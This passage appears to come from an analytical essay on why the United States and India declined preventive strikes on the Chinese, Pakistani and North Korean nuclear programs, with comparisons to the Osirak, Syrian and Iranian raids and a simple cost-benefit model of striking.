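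As a result, estimates of the arsenal vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) estimated around 50 assembled warheads, and SIPRI raised its figure to 60 for January 2026. In August 2026, Donald Trump put the number at 57. The South Korean government called this close to the 50 to 60 it had heard from international organizations (Financial News, 2026), but one of its officials was citing SIPRI, so his agreement adds little evidence. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reported a much higher figure from a South Korean think tank, which also thought the arsenal could reach 400 by 2040. The think tank based its figures on assumed production rates at the enrichment plants, where the uncertainty is greatest.

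### American options in 2003 and 2017

For a few months in 2003, as in June 1994, the fuel was at a known place and North Korea needed time to extract the plutonium. Bush wrote in his memoirs that in February he told the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, that he would have to consider a military strike if diplomacy failed. In early March the Pentagon sent 24 long-range bombers to Guam. But Bush was about to invade Iraq, and South Korea's new president, Roh Moo-hyun, firmly opposed using force. Park and Kidron (2026) write in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* that Roh, like his two predecessors, never considered military action.

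North Korea had at most one or two bombs in early 2003, so fear of nuclear retaliation probably mattered little. The opportunity for a preventive strike ended once the plutonium had left the reprocessing plant.

By 2017 North Korea's weapons were a reason not to attack. That July it tested its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, and in August Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said the options included preventive war. That winter newspapers reported that some officials favored a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack on one missile or test site meant to frighten Kim Jong Un without starting a war. The White House had been about to nominate Victor Cha as ambassador to South Korea but dropped him after he objected. Cha wrote in The Washington Post that a strike would only delay the program, and that if Kim was too reckless to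 be deterred, nobody could count on a small strike to make him careful.

In the fall of 2017, Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff replied in writing to questions from members of Congress that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

An attacker's chance of destroying every warhead falls as the arsenal grows. If an attack has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each warhead, independently of the others, it has a 90 percent chance of destroying all of them when there are two, 36 percent when there are 20, and 5 percent when there are 60. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, at least one of the 60 would survive almost half the time, and a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in Seoul or Tokyo.

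North Korea, too, has tested missiles able to reach all of the American homeland, according to an American intelligence assessment quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). North Korea probably had ten or fewer such missiles in 2025. In 2022 it adopted a law on when it would use nuclear weapons, which some analysts think lowered the threshold for using them. Park and Kidron consider a strike today hardly thinkable, since it would almost certainly bring a nuclear response.

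### What the forecasters got right

Of the predictions officials made in 1963 and 1964 about a nuclear China, Robert Johnson's have held up best. He expected Chinese leaders to be cautious. In more than sixty years China has not used a nuclear weapon, and no Chinese threat to use one has caused a crisis with the United States. From 1965 to 1969 China sent about 320,000 troops to North Vietnam, mostly engineers and anti-aircraft crews, but they did not fight American ground forces.

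The main evidence against him is Zhenbao, where China attacked Soviet troops less than five years after its first test, even though the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Mao apparently wanted to deter Soviet pressure on the border with one sharp blow, and he badly misjudged the reaction. That partly bears out the Air Force general who had warned in 1962 that China might misjudge its strength, although he feared that such a mistake would lead to nuclear war, and this one did not.

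In their July 1963 estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders would probably react rationally to having the bomb, but did not exclude "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing of the State Department wanted that passage removed. He complained that the analysts were only making sure they could later claim to have warned of whatever happened.

Kennedy was mostly wrong about how China would behave with nuclear weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, he told a French minister that the fear of mutual destruction would restrain Soviet leaders but not the Chinese, who he said would sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people because they valued human life less. Hunt calls Kennedy's fears racialized but adds that Mao had seemed to confirm them. In a 1957 speech in Moscow, Mao had said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism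 would be gone. Mao's conduct did not match the speech, and by February 1972 Nixon was in Beijing seeking Chinese help against the Soviet Union.

Kennedy expected China to become the main antagonist of the United States, a view that looks a little better from 2026 than it did from 1972, because many American officials now share it. Robert Johnson's judgment that the bomb would not change the balance among the major states held for about half a century, and American officials are arguing about whether it would still hold if China had 1,000 warheads. The prediction that any serious conflict with China by 1980 could cost 100 million American lives was wrong, because China did not deploy a missile that could reach most American cities until 1981.

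### The spread from one country to the next

American officials also feared that one new nuclear power would lead to another. Hunt lists the countries they had in mind after China: Japan, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Taiwan, Israel and Egypt, and eventually even West Germany and Sweden, but not North Korea. Of the nine listed, India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons today, and Israel had begun its program before China's test. Taiwan started a secret program after 1964, and the United States made it stop, first in the 1970s and finally in 1988.

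Robert Johnson had rightly picked out India as the country most likely to follow China, and India tested a device on 18 May 1974. China's bomb clearly mattered to India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. Within weeks of the Chinese test, Indian politicians and scientists were arguing in public for an Indian bomb. In 1998 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to Bill Clinton to explain India's new tests and began with China, "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders". But India waited almost ten years after China's test, and many historians think that Indira Gandhi's troubles at home and the ambitions of India's scientists had more to do with the timing of the 1974 test.

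Bhutto decided to seek the bomb in January 1972, two years before India's test, which made the program more urgent and gave him a public reason for it. China then helped Pakistan, partly because Pakistan could keep India occupied. As early as 1961, a Chinese minister had said that more countries with nuclear weapons would make war less likely, according to a CIA bulletin that Burr published.

The fear of a chain reaction also had a useful result, the Nonproliferation Treaty. Rusk said in late 1963 that 95 percent of the American interest in a nonproliferation agreement was due to China. Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Indonesia and Egypt all joined the treaty, though most also had American protection or other reasons to do without a bomb.

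No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the direct harm from the three arsenals has come from tests, crises and attacks that the weapons emboldened their owners to make. China tested more than 20 nuclear devices in the open air up to 1980, and the fallout reached people in Xinjiang whose illnesses nobody has properly counted. In 1999, a year after its own tests, Pakistan started the Kargil war by sending soldiers across the line of control in Kashmir, probably because it believed India would not dare to launch a full invasion in response. In 2010 a North Korean submarine sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later that year North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island. North Korea had made comparable attacks before it had nuclear weapons, so the weapons explain less of its behavior than of Pakistan's.

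Nuclear weapons have not prevented war between India and Pakistan either. In May 2025 Indian forces struck Pakistani bases that SIPRI believes have nuclear missions. Dawn (2025) quoted Korda as saying afterward that the fighting showed that nuclear weapons "do not prevent conflict" and bring immense risks of escalation. SIPRI does, however, credit both governments with deliberately keeping the fighting conventional.

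So far, China and Pakistan have done more harm by spreading nuclear technology than with their own arsenals. Chinese help made Pakistan's bomb easier to build, and Iran's program began with Kahuta's centrifuges. That program led to two decades of sanctions and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's enrichment plants. The network that supplied Iran also helped North Korea with uranium, now the fastest-growing part of its arsenal.

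North Korea became a supplier too. Its engineers helped Syria build a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, before it had started up. Ashton Carter had feared that North Korea would sell plutonium or weapons, but it is not known to have done so.

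## Why the strikes were declined: the cases compared

The table below compares the three decisions across eight possible constraints. The Pakistani column covers India's decision, because India had aircraft within range of Kahuta and a motive to attack it. A constraint is marked "decisive" if the outcome might well have been different without it, "contributing" if it made a strike less attractive, and "absent" if there is little sign that it mattered.

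| Constraint | China, 1963–64 (American decision) | Pakistan, 1981–84 (Indian decision) | North Korea, 1994 (American decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of targets | Contributing: Robert Johnson doubted that analysts had found every plant | Absent: the Indian Air Force thought it could destroy Kahuta | Absent: planners knew the buildings and accepted that older plutonium was out of reach |
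| Expected delay | Contributing: four to five years, by Robert Johnson's estimate | Absent: accounts of the planning do not mention it | Absent: planners expected many years |
| Retaliation | Contributing: the Joint Chiefs feared attacks on American allies in Asia | Decisive: the 1981 study predicted full-scale war, and Munir Ahmad Khan reportedly threatened Trombay | Decisive: commanders predicted hundreds of thousands of casualties |
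| Consent of allies or rivals | Decisive: Soviet leaders would not discuss joint action | Contributing: Washington opposed a raid, and China might have helped Pakistan | Contributing: South Korea, whose troops and bases a war would need, feared destruction |
| Competing priorities | Contributing: Lyndon Johnson wanted to keep China out of Vietnam | Absent for India, though Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan | Absent: the United States was not fighting another large war |
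| Domestic politics | Contributing: Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace | Absent: accounts of the planning do not mention it | Absent: participants gave other reasons |
| Legal and moral objection | Contributing: Robert Johnson found no legal basis, and advisers rejected an "unprovoked" attack | Absent: the reported arguments concerned war and radiation | Absent: officials argued about casualties, not law |
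| Peaceful alternative | Absent: China would not sign the test ban | Absent: Zia denied the program and kept enriching | Contributing: Kim Il Sung offered a freeze before Clinton had to choose |

The evidence is best for China, where officials wrote down their reasons at the time. The four advisers who met on 15 September 1964 rejected unilateral action but left open a joint attack with the Soviet Union. The Soviet refusal was the most consistent constraint. Burr and Richelson write that Khrushchev showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject of a nuclear China at their Vienna summit in June 1961, two years before Harriman tried again in Moscow. Calling the refusal decisive is still partly a guess, because seven of the eight constraints applied to China and removing one might have changed nothing.

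The evidence is weakest for Pakistan, since much of it comes from Levy and Scott-Clark's book. If they are right that Indira Gandhi canceled an Israeli raid in 1984 after an American warning, then the lack of American consent was the decisive constraint that year.

For North Korea, the evidence comes mainly from the participants' recollections. Clinton never had to decide whether to strike. Kim Il Sung's offer was only a contributing reason that no strike took place, because without it Clinton would probably have turned to sanctions and reinforcements before considering bombing. The risk of war made a strike a last resort, since the planners were otherwise confident that it would work.

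All eight constraints are drawbacks of striking or obstacles to it. A government may also decline to strike because it does not think the rival's bomb will do it much harm, as Robert Johnson argued about China. Scholars disagree about whether that judgment depends mainly on the leader or on the circumstances.

### Leaders' beliefs about the bomb

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that leaders form their views of nuclear weapons before they take office, and that these views determine whether they consider force at all. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, explains her theory and raises several objections to it. In Whitlark's account, a leader leaves force aside if he believes that the spread of nuclear weapons generally makes war less likely, because the destruction a nuclear war would cause makes everyone cautious, and that he can deter the particular country building them.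 She counts a leader as having considered force only if he assigned part of the government to work on it and asked for studies of whether an attack was feasible.

Whitlark compares Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who faced the same Chinese program within a year of each other. Kennedy had long worried about nuclear accidents and feared that each new nuclear power would lead to another, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Whitlark calls Johnson a "weak optimist" who came to office with unsophisticated views of world affairs and did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack. According to Georgia Tech, where she teaches, she extended the argument in a later book to George H. W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush and several Israeli prime ministers.

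Her theory explains Kennedy's interest in an attack well, but it is less useful for explaining why he or Clinton did not order one. Officials under both presidents wrote strike plans, so both men count as having considered force.

The difference between Kennedy and Johnson is also harder to attribute to the president than it looks, because their circumstances differed too. When Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow in July 1963, he did not know that Khrushchev would refuse, he had no air plan, and he had probably not seen any careful study of what a Chinese bomb would mean. By September 1964, Johnson's advisers knew of the refusal and had both a plan and a study. Volpe adds that Kennedy had already ordered the military studies, so Johnson could consider force without asking for any. Johnson may have looked at the options and decided that it was too late.

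Other evidence supports Volpe's reading. Johnson told a reporter that he could not let China and Goldwater get the bomb at the same time, and he approved an approach to Dobrynin that could have led to a joint attack. Johnson's Gilpatric panel also discussed force, but Whitlark leaves the panel out because its members were outside advisers. That follows from her definition, but it is odd to say that a president never considered an option that his own panel was debating.

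George H. W. Bush fits the theory worst. Whitlark lists him among the presidents who did not consider force, in his case against North Korea. But Volpe points out that several of his senior officials, including Cheney, were strongly pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. Cheney objected to discussing force in 1991 for tactical reasons, not out of optimism.

Whitlark also lists Jimmy Carter as not having considered force against Pakistan, but her table does not show whether he was an optimist. He did not act like one, since his government cut off aid to Pakistan over the enrichment plant.

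Volpe's broadest objection is that few officials in Washington have been optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War many thought the danger depended on which country was getting the bomb, and afterward almost all thought any spread was dangerous. If pessimists were common and strikes were rare, most pessimists must have had some reason other than optimism for holding back.

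### The size of the coming shift in power

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, explain the same decisions without reference to leaders' personalities. They argue that a preventive attack is rational only if it would do the attacker less harm than living with the rival's bomb. States with weak conventional forces need nuclear weapons more than strong states do, but their enemies can also stop them more easily. They conclude that weak states without allies cannot get the bomb, however much they want it. They class China, Pakistan and North Korea as "loose allies" of a stronger power, along with countries such as Israel and Taiwan.

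*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) uses a mathematical model in which two states bargain over something both want. Either can start a war, which has an uncertain outcome and harms both. A state about to acquire a new weapon could avoid an attack by promising not to use it to demand more, but nobody could enforce the promise. Its stronger rival therefore compares a war now with the worse bargain it would have to accept later.

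In the simplest case, the shift in power is certain and permanent, and both sides care about the future as much as the present. War then pays for the stronger side only if

p − q > a + b

where p is its chance of winning a war today, q is its chance once the rival has the weapon, and a and b are the costs of war to the two sides, measured as shares of what they are bargaining over. The rival's cost counts because the rival also wants to avoid war, so the stronger side can hold out for a better settlement than its chances in a war would justify.

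Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning would fall from 90 to 50 percent, and a war would cause losses equal to 10 percent of the stake for one side and 20 percent for the other. The 40-point drop is larger than the combined losses of 30, so an attack is worthwhile. If a war would cause losses of 25 percent for each side, the combined losses would be 50, and an attack would not be worthwhile.

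Bas and Coe find that war becomes more likely as the expected shift in power becomes larger, more probable and more lasting. Leaders act on the shift they expect, which may not be the one that happens. Bas and Coe suggest that Truman held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because he wrongly thought the Soviets would take a long time to copy the bomb.

This fits the American decision on China fairly well. In 1964, according to *China versus the United States*, the United States had 29,463 nuclear warheads and an economy more than four times the size of China's, and China had no means of attacking the American homeland. A few Chinese bombs would not have changed that for years. China would also have been hard to fight near its own borders, where its large population and terrain gave it a major advantage against an invader. A war would have been difficult and would have prevented only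 a small loss of power.

India's case fits the theory badly. Pakistan's bomb threatened to take away much of India's conventional military advantage, and Indian officials could expect the change to be permanent. The Kargil war later showed how much India stood to lose. One could defend the theory by pointing to the damage India would have suffered in a war in which Pakistan bombed Trombay. But India's victory in 1971 suggests that Pakistan was weak enough that India should have been able to stop its program without heavy losses.

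North Korea is an even harder case for Debs and Monteiro. By 1994 it was poor, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and China's protection was doubtful. Its artillery near Seoul could still inflict heavy losses if it was attacked. If "strong" means having the forces to inflict such losses, then North Korea was strong and the theory holds. But an observer could then call any country strong once its enemies had decided not to attack it. To test the theory, somebody would have to estimate the losses from a war without knowing what the enemies decided.

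Another problem is that Bas and Coe model a war that ends the rivalry for good, and none of the planned strikes was that kind of war. They mention limited attacks only briefly, noting that these would probably do less damage but might have to be repeated. Robert Johnson also worried that a strike on China might have to be repeated.

### Waiting for the last moment

The expected shift in power can stay the same for years while a government's interest in attacking rises and falls. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) attributes this to the progress of the rival's program and to what other governments know about it. A government that cannot get a deal watches the program and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Chance plays a large part, because nobody can predict when the rival's engineers will succeed or when foreign analysts will find out.

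Suppose a program in its final stage has a 40 percent chance each year of producing a bomb, and that at the start of each year foreign analysts have a 50 percent chance of discovering that it has reached that stage. The bomb will then take them by surprise 29 percent of the time. If their chance of discovery is 80 percent, the figure falls to 9 percent.

American behavior toward North Korea fits this pattern. Washington negotiated for more than two years while inspectors argued over a few grams of plutonium, and the Pentagon prepared for war only after North Korea had unloaded enough fuel for four or five bombs.

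In the Chinese and Pakistani cases, American leaders became less interested in stopping the bomb by force when they knew, or thought they knew, that it was close. In September 1964 Rusk thought the exact date of the Chinese test did not matter, because he had already accepted that a test was coming. Kenneth Adelman told Reagan in 1986 that Pakistan could make enough uranium for a bomb, and Reagan continued aid to the country.

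*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that peace prevails when a rival's decision to build up its power is perfectly visible, because the threat of attack deters the rival from trying. Secrecy is more dangerous, since it may tempt the rival to present its new power as an accomplished fact, and other governments may then attack on mere suspicion. Washington knew about all three programs years before the first tests. There was peace, but the threat of attack did not stop any of the three countries from building a bomb, most likely because their leaders did not find the threat convincing.

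Bas and Coe also conclude that a deal to stop a nuclear program is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without it. The best times for a deal are early, when the program is rudimentary, and late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one has a reason to refuse an early offer.

The Agreed Framework looks like a deal made late. North Korea refused the inspectors' demands in 1993, and a year later, with its spent reactor fuel in a cooling pond, it obtained a promise of two large reactors and years of free oil. Washington could not get a deal with Mao or Zia, who had less reason to fear an American attack.

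### The neighbor's readiness to bear a war

Park and Kidron think North Korea got the bomb because South Korea, the neighbor it threatened, was not willing to risk a war over Yongbyon. Israel, by contrast, was willing to attack the programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran and bear the consequences. The usual explanation is instead that American diplomacy failed, and some scholars treat North Korea as an exception to every theory.

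In his memoirs, Kim Young-sam describes summoning the American ambassador, James Laney, and pleading with him to stop the strike. Kim insisted that a war would kill countless people and ruin the South Korean economy, and that by allowing one he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people." Comparisons between North Korea and Iran became more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the date given in RSIS's *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula*. *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's* (Kuhn, 2026) made this comparison from Seoul that May.

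The argument also applies to India. Its own cities would have suffered in a war over Kahuta, and its leaders repeatedly decided that the risk was too high.

China fits the pattern poorly because Taiwan, the neighbor with the most to fear from a Chinese bomb, had leaders who were eager to attack. They lacked the bombers, and Washington would not supply them. Israel may also have lacked the means to attack Kahuta.

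It's also hard to separate a government's willingness to strike from its exposure to retaliation. Iraq had no border with Israel in 1981 and few ways to hit back, while thousands of North Korean guns stood within reach of greater Seoul. An Israeli prime minister facing the same threat might have opposed a strike too. South Korean President Kim Young-sam's opposition may also have mattered less in 1994 than he claimed.

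### A rule for when to strike

Each of these explanations is partly about the size of some cost or benefit. A simple inequality puts them together. A government should strike only if

V × s > w × C + P

where V is the value of delaying the rival's program, s is the chance that the strike achieves the delay, w is the probability that the strike leads to war, C is the cost of that war, and P is the political cost of the strike itself. Whitlark's argument is largely about V, because a leader who thinks he can deter a nuclear rival will not pay much to delay one. The argument about the shift in power concerns both V and C. Park and Kidron's argument is about who pays C.

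Robert Johnson's study of China comes close to this reasoning. In these terms, he thought V was small and P was large, so a strike could fail the test even if w was close to zero.

The North Korean case can be illustrated with numbers, though nobody in 1994 is known to have calculated the decision this way and several of the inputs are guesses. The example uses Oberdorfer's figure of 542,000 American and South Korean military casualties for a war. It assumes that a strike had a 90 percent chance (s) of achieving its delay, and that a North Korean nuclear attack on a city would cause 500,000 casualties. The value of the delay (V) depends on how much it would reduce the chance of such an attack. If it reduced the chance by 5 percentage points, V would be 25,000 casualties avoided (0.05 × 500,000), and V × s would be 22,500.

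The political cost is the hardest to express in casualties. Suppose that Clinton would have accepted the damage to American alliances in order to prevent 5,000 casualties, but not for any smaller number. The highest acceptable probability of war is (V × s − P) / C:

| Reduction in the chance of a nuclear attack | V × s, in casualties | Highest acceptable chance of war, ignoring political cost | Highest acceptable chance of war, with political cost |
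|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 4,500 | 0.8 percent | None |
| 5 percentage points | 22,500 | 4.2 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 20 percentage points | 90,000 | 16.6 percent | 15.7 percent |

In the first row, the political damage is larger than the benefit, so the strike is not justified even if there is no risk of war. In the second, a 4 percent chance of war rules it out once Clinton counts the political damage. If he thought the chance of war was 10 percent, the delay would have had to reduce the chance of a nuclear attack by about 13 percentage points to justify a strike. Ashton Carter considered the risk worth taking, so on these assumptions he must have thought either that war was quite unlikely or that a nuclear-armed North Korea was very dangerous. He did fear that North Korea would sell plutonium, which this calculation leaves out and which would raise V.

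Other omissions make the strike look better than it was. The 542,000 casualties exclude civilians. If civilians doubled the total, every acceptable probability in the table would fall by half.

The calculation also assumes no risk of war without a strike, although North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. If sanctions and reinforcements already carried a 5 percent risk, a strike with a 9 percent risk would add only 4 percentage points. In that case, if Clinton was choosing between a strike and sanctions, he should have compared those 4 points with the table.

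Kim Il Sung's offer of a freeze reduced V from the value of stopping the program at Yongbyon to the value of whatever a strike could add to the freeze. A strike would probably have added little, because the freeze covered the same reactors and reprocessing plant, and neither bombs nor inspectors could reach any plutonium that North Korea had already hidden. The main remaining advantage of a strike was that it did not depend on North Korea keeping its word.

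## What the strikes would probably have achieved

Nobody can know what bombing Lanzhou, Kahuta or Yongbyon would have done, so any estimate has to come from programs that were attacked, and the comparison is fair only between programs at a similar stage. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns in a summary of work on Iraq that bombing a research reactor may have very different effects from bombing a country that is mastering every step of making nuclear fuel. A country with its own designs, workshops and engineers can start again without the outside help that a country with one foreign-built reactor may need.

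Iraq had no bomb ten years after Israel destroyed its reactor, but that counts as a delay only if Iraq would otherwise have had one by then. Israel also chose to bomb one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, each the most important plant in its country's program. China, Pakistan and North Korea were harder to hit or more dangerous to provoke, so the record of actual strikes probably overstates what the rejected ones would have achieved.

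### The record of attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, listed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Governments were more likely to do either if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly authoritarian, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Other researchers reran the published version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), with the original data and code and got the same result for past conflict, an effect almost three times its standard error. Their rerun confirms the calculation but not the list of cases, which can't include plans that stayed secret.

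All three rejected strikes fit the pattern. The United States had fought China and North Korea in the Korean War, India had fought Pakistan three times, and all three targets had authoritarian governments.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation does not deter attackers. That seems to contradict the decisions on Kahuta and Yongbyon, where fear of war was probably decisive. Part of the explanation may be that a government still counts as having seriously considered a strike if it planned one and then dropped it for fear of war. Peacetime attacks were also too rare to show much about the final decision to strike. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

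In 2011 they published a second study, which tested whether attacks work by examining 16 cases from 1942 to 2007 in which a government used force to delay a nuclear weapons program. The peacetime attacks caused small delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important plants were. Fuhrmann gives examples of both problems in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's reactors, and set production back by a few months. In 1991 American aircraft left some Iraqi nuclear plants untouched, partly because nobody in Washington knew about them.

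The two authors found that the successful strikes came when the target country was still far from having a bomb, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case. But their evidence on peacetime strikes comes from two raids, and scholars still argue about the more famous one.

### What the Osirak raid did to Iraq

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, claimed more cautiously that the raid only set the program back, but by enough that Saddam Hussein had no bomb in the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspectors kept him from building one.

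Both claims depend on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collected the estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The last column below shows how long Iraq would have needed to reach the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
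| French officials | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

Iraq would also have had to keep the work secret. French technicians were at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have required extra fuel, which only France supplied. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could have shut the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during those months and that the agency afterward accounted for all the fuel. North Korea later expelled its inspectors, but it made its own reactor fuel, whereas Iraq would have been left without any.

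Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid on Osirak set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, though the program had to take a slower and more difficult route. She called Iraq's earlier efforts "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*). Within about three months of the raid, Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. By Reiter's account, the program then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

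Some of these witnesses had reasons to distort their accounts. Scientists who worked for Saddam Hussein may prefer to remember their work before 1981 as peaceful. Khidhir Hamza, who said that Saddam had ordered a bomb in 1979, changed his account of the inspections several times, and a former colleague came to think that he exaggerated. But records captured after the 2003 invasion show that Saddam told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. He probably wanted a bomb before the raid but didn't fund the work properly until afterward.

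Tamsett argues that the raid worked because it forced Iraq to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which its engineers never mastered. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, but it also had equipment to make more and plans for 1,000. Albright estimated that it could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Saddam invaded Kuwait that month, and the war that followed stopped the program. The bombing missed parts of it, which inspectors found and destroyed.

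The Osirak raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb by a few years at most, and perhaps not at all, because the reactor was poorly suited to making one. Some of the program's later growth might have happened without the raid, since Iraq was at war with Iran and Saddam would eventually have noticed the reactor's limits. The Syrian raid of 2007 seems to have been more successful. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, and the Arms Control Association article attributes such cases to a lack of scientists who could start again.

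### Iran after the bombing of 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the engineers to rebuild. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear program in 2025.

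The bombing began on 13 June 2025. The day before, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, according to Fakti's *IAEA warns about Iran*. The United States joined in on 22 June, using its heaviest bombs against Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The fighting stopped two days later. The damaged sites that had held nuclear material included the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the uranium conversion and fuel factories at Isfahan (IAEA, 2025).

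American officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's program. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July a Pentagon spokesman said it was one to two years. In September Albright's institute judged that the attacks had severely damaged Iran's ability to make centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, Iran International reported. These judgments concern buildings and machines, which are partly visible in satellite images.

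Iran's enriched uranium is harder to assess. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's threshold of 25 kilograms each. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 97 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, compared with roughly 70 percent for enriching it to the limit Reagan set for Pakistan. A small hidden centrifuge hall could therefore do the remaining enrichment. The whole stock would weigh only about 650 kilograms as uranium hexafluoride, so one or two trucks could carry it. Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have survived, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

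The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first attack ended, and hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reports that Grossi said in June that inspectors would return to the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. By November the inspectors had not returned.

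Inspectors have been back to the Bushehr power station, but not to any of the bombed plants. IAEA officials wrote in a November report that they did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Grossi told the board that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to a weapon, though he has not presented evidence that it did.

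Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the gap in the agency's knowledge. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the board that the gap "has a cause, namely the massive unlawful military attacks" (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Iranian officials also fear that inspectors' findings could help the Americans choose targets. In September they said that bomb damage blocked access to the underground sites (Mohammed 2026, *Grossi*), while the EU told the same board that no technical reason kept inspectors out. Iran's nuclear chief has since demanded that the agency condemn the strikes before it asks for inspections (The Times of Israel 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

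Iran is not known to have built a bomb in the year and a half since the first attack, and it has probably lost most of its known enrichment capacity. But before June 2025 inspectors could regularly measure its 60 percent uranium, and now they don't know where it is. Governments that bomb a program under inspection should expect to lose track of nuclear material.

### What the rejected strikes could have delayed

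The ranges below are rough estimates of the delay, measured from the date of the strike and assuming that the bombs hit their intended targets.

| Strike | Known targets | Probable delay | Probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | One important plant and one misidentified factory | None to about five years | Rebuilding underground; possibly attacks on Taiwan or American bases |
| Kahuta, 1981–84 | The main plant, but not every workshop or store | A few months to three years | Probably war with India |
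| Yongbyon, June 1994 | Every major plutonium plant | Five to ten years for new plutonium, but possibly one or two for the fuel in the pond | Expulsion of inspectors; possibly a full-scale war |

The Chinese range is wide because the delay depended on whether and when a strike destroyed Lanzhou. Bombing Baotou alone would probably not have delayed the first test at all. A raid in the spring of 1964 that also wrecked Lanzhou might have come too late to stop the test, since the plant had been producing weapons uranium since January, but it would have left China unable to make more. China's next source of bomb material was a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, which American analysts had not counted. It started up in late 1966, and China first tested a device containing plutonium in December 1968. Destroying Lanzhou in 1964 but missing Jiuquan would therefore have held China to a handful of bombs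 for about four years. If American aircraft had wrecked Lanzhou in 1963, before it produced anything, the first test might have slipped by about five years, which is close to Robert Johnson's estimate.

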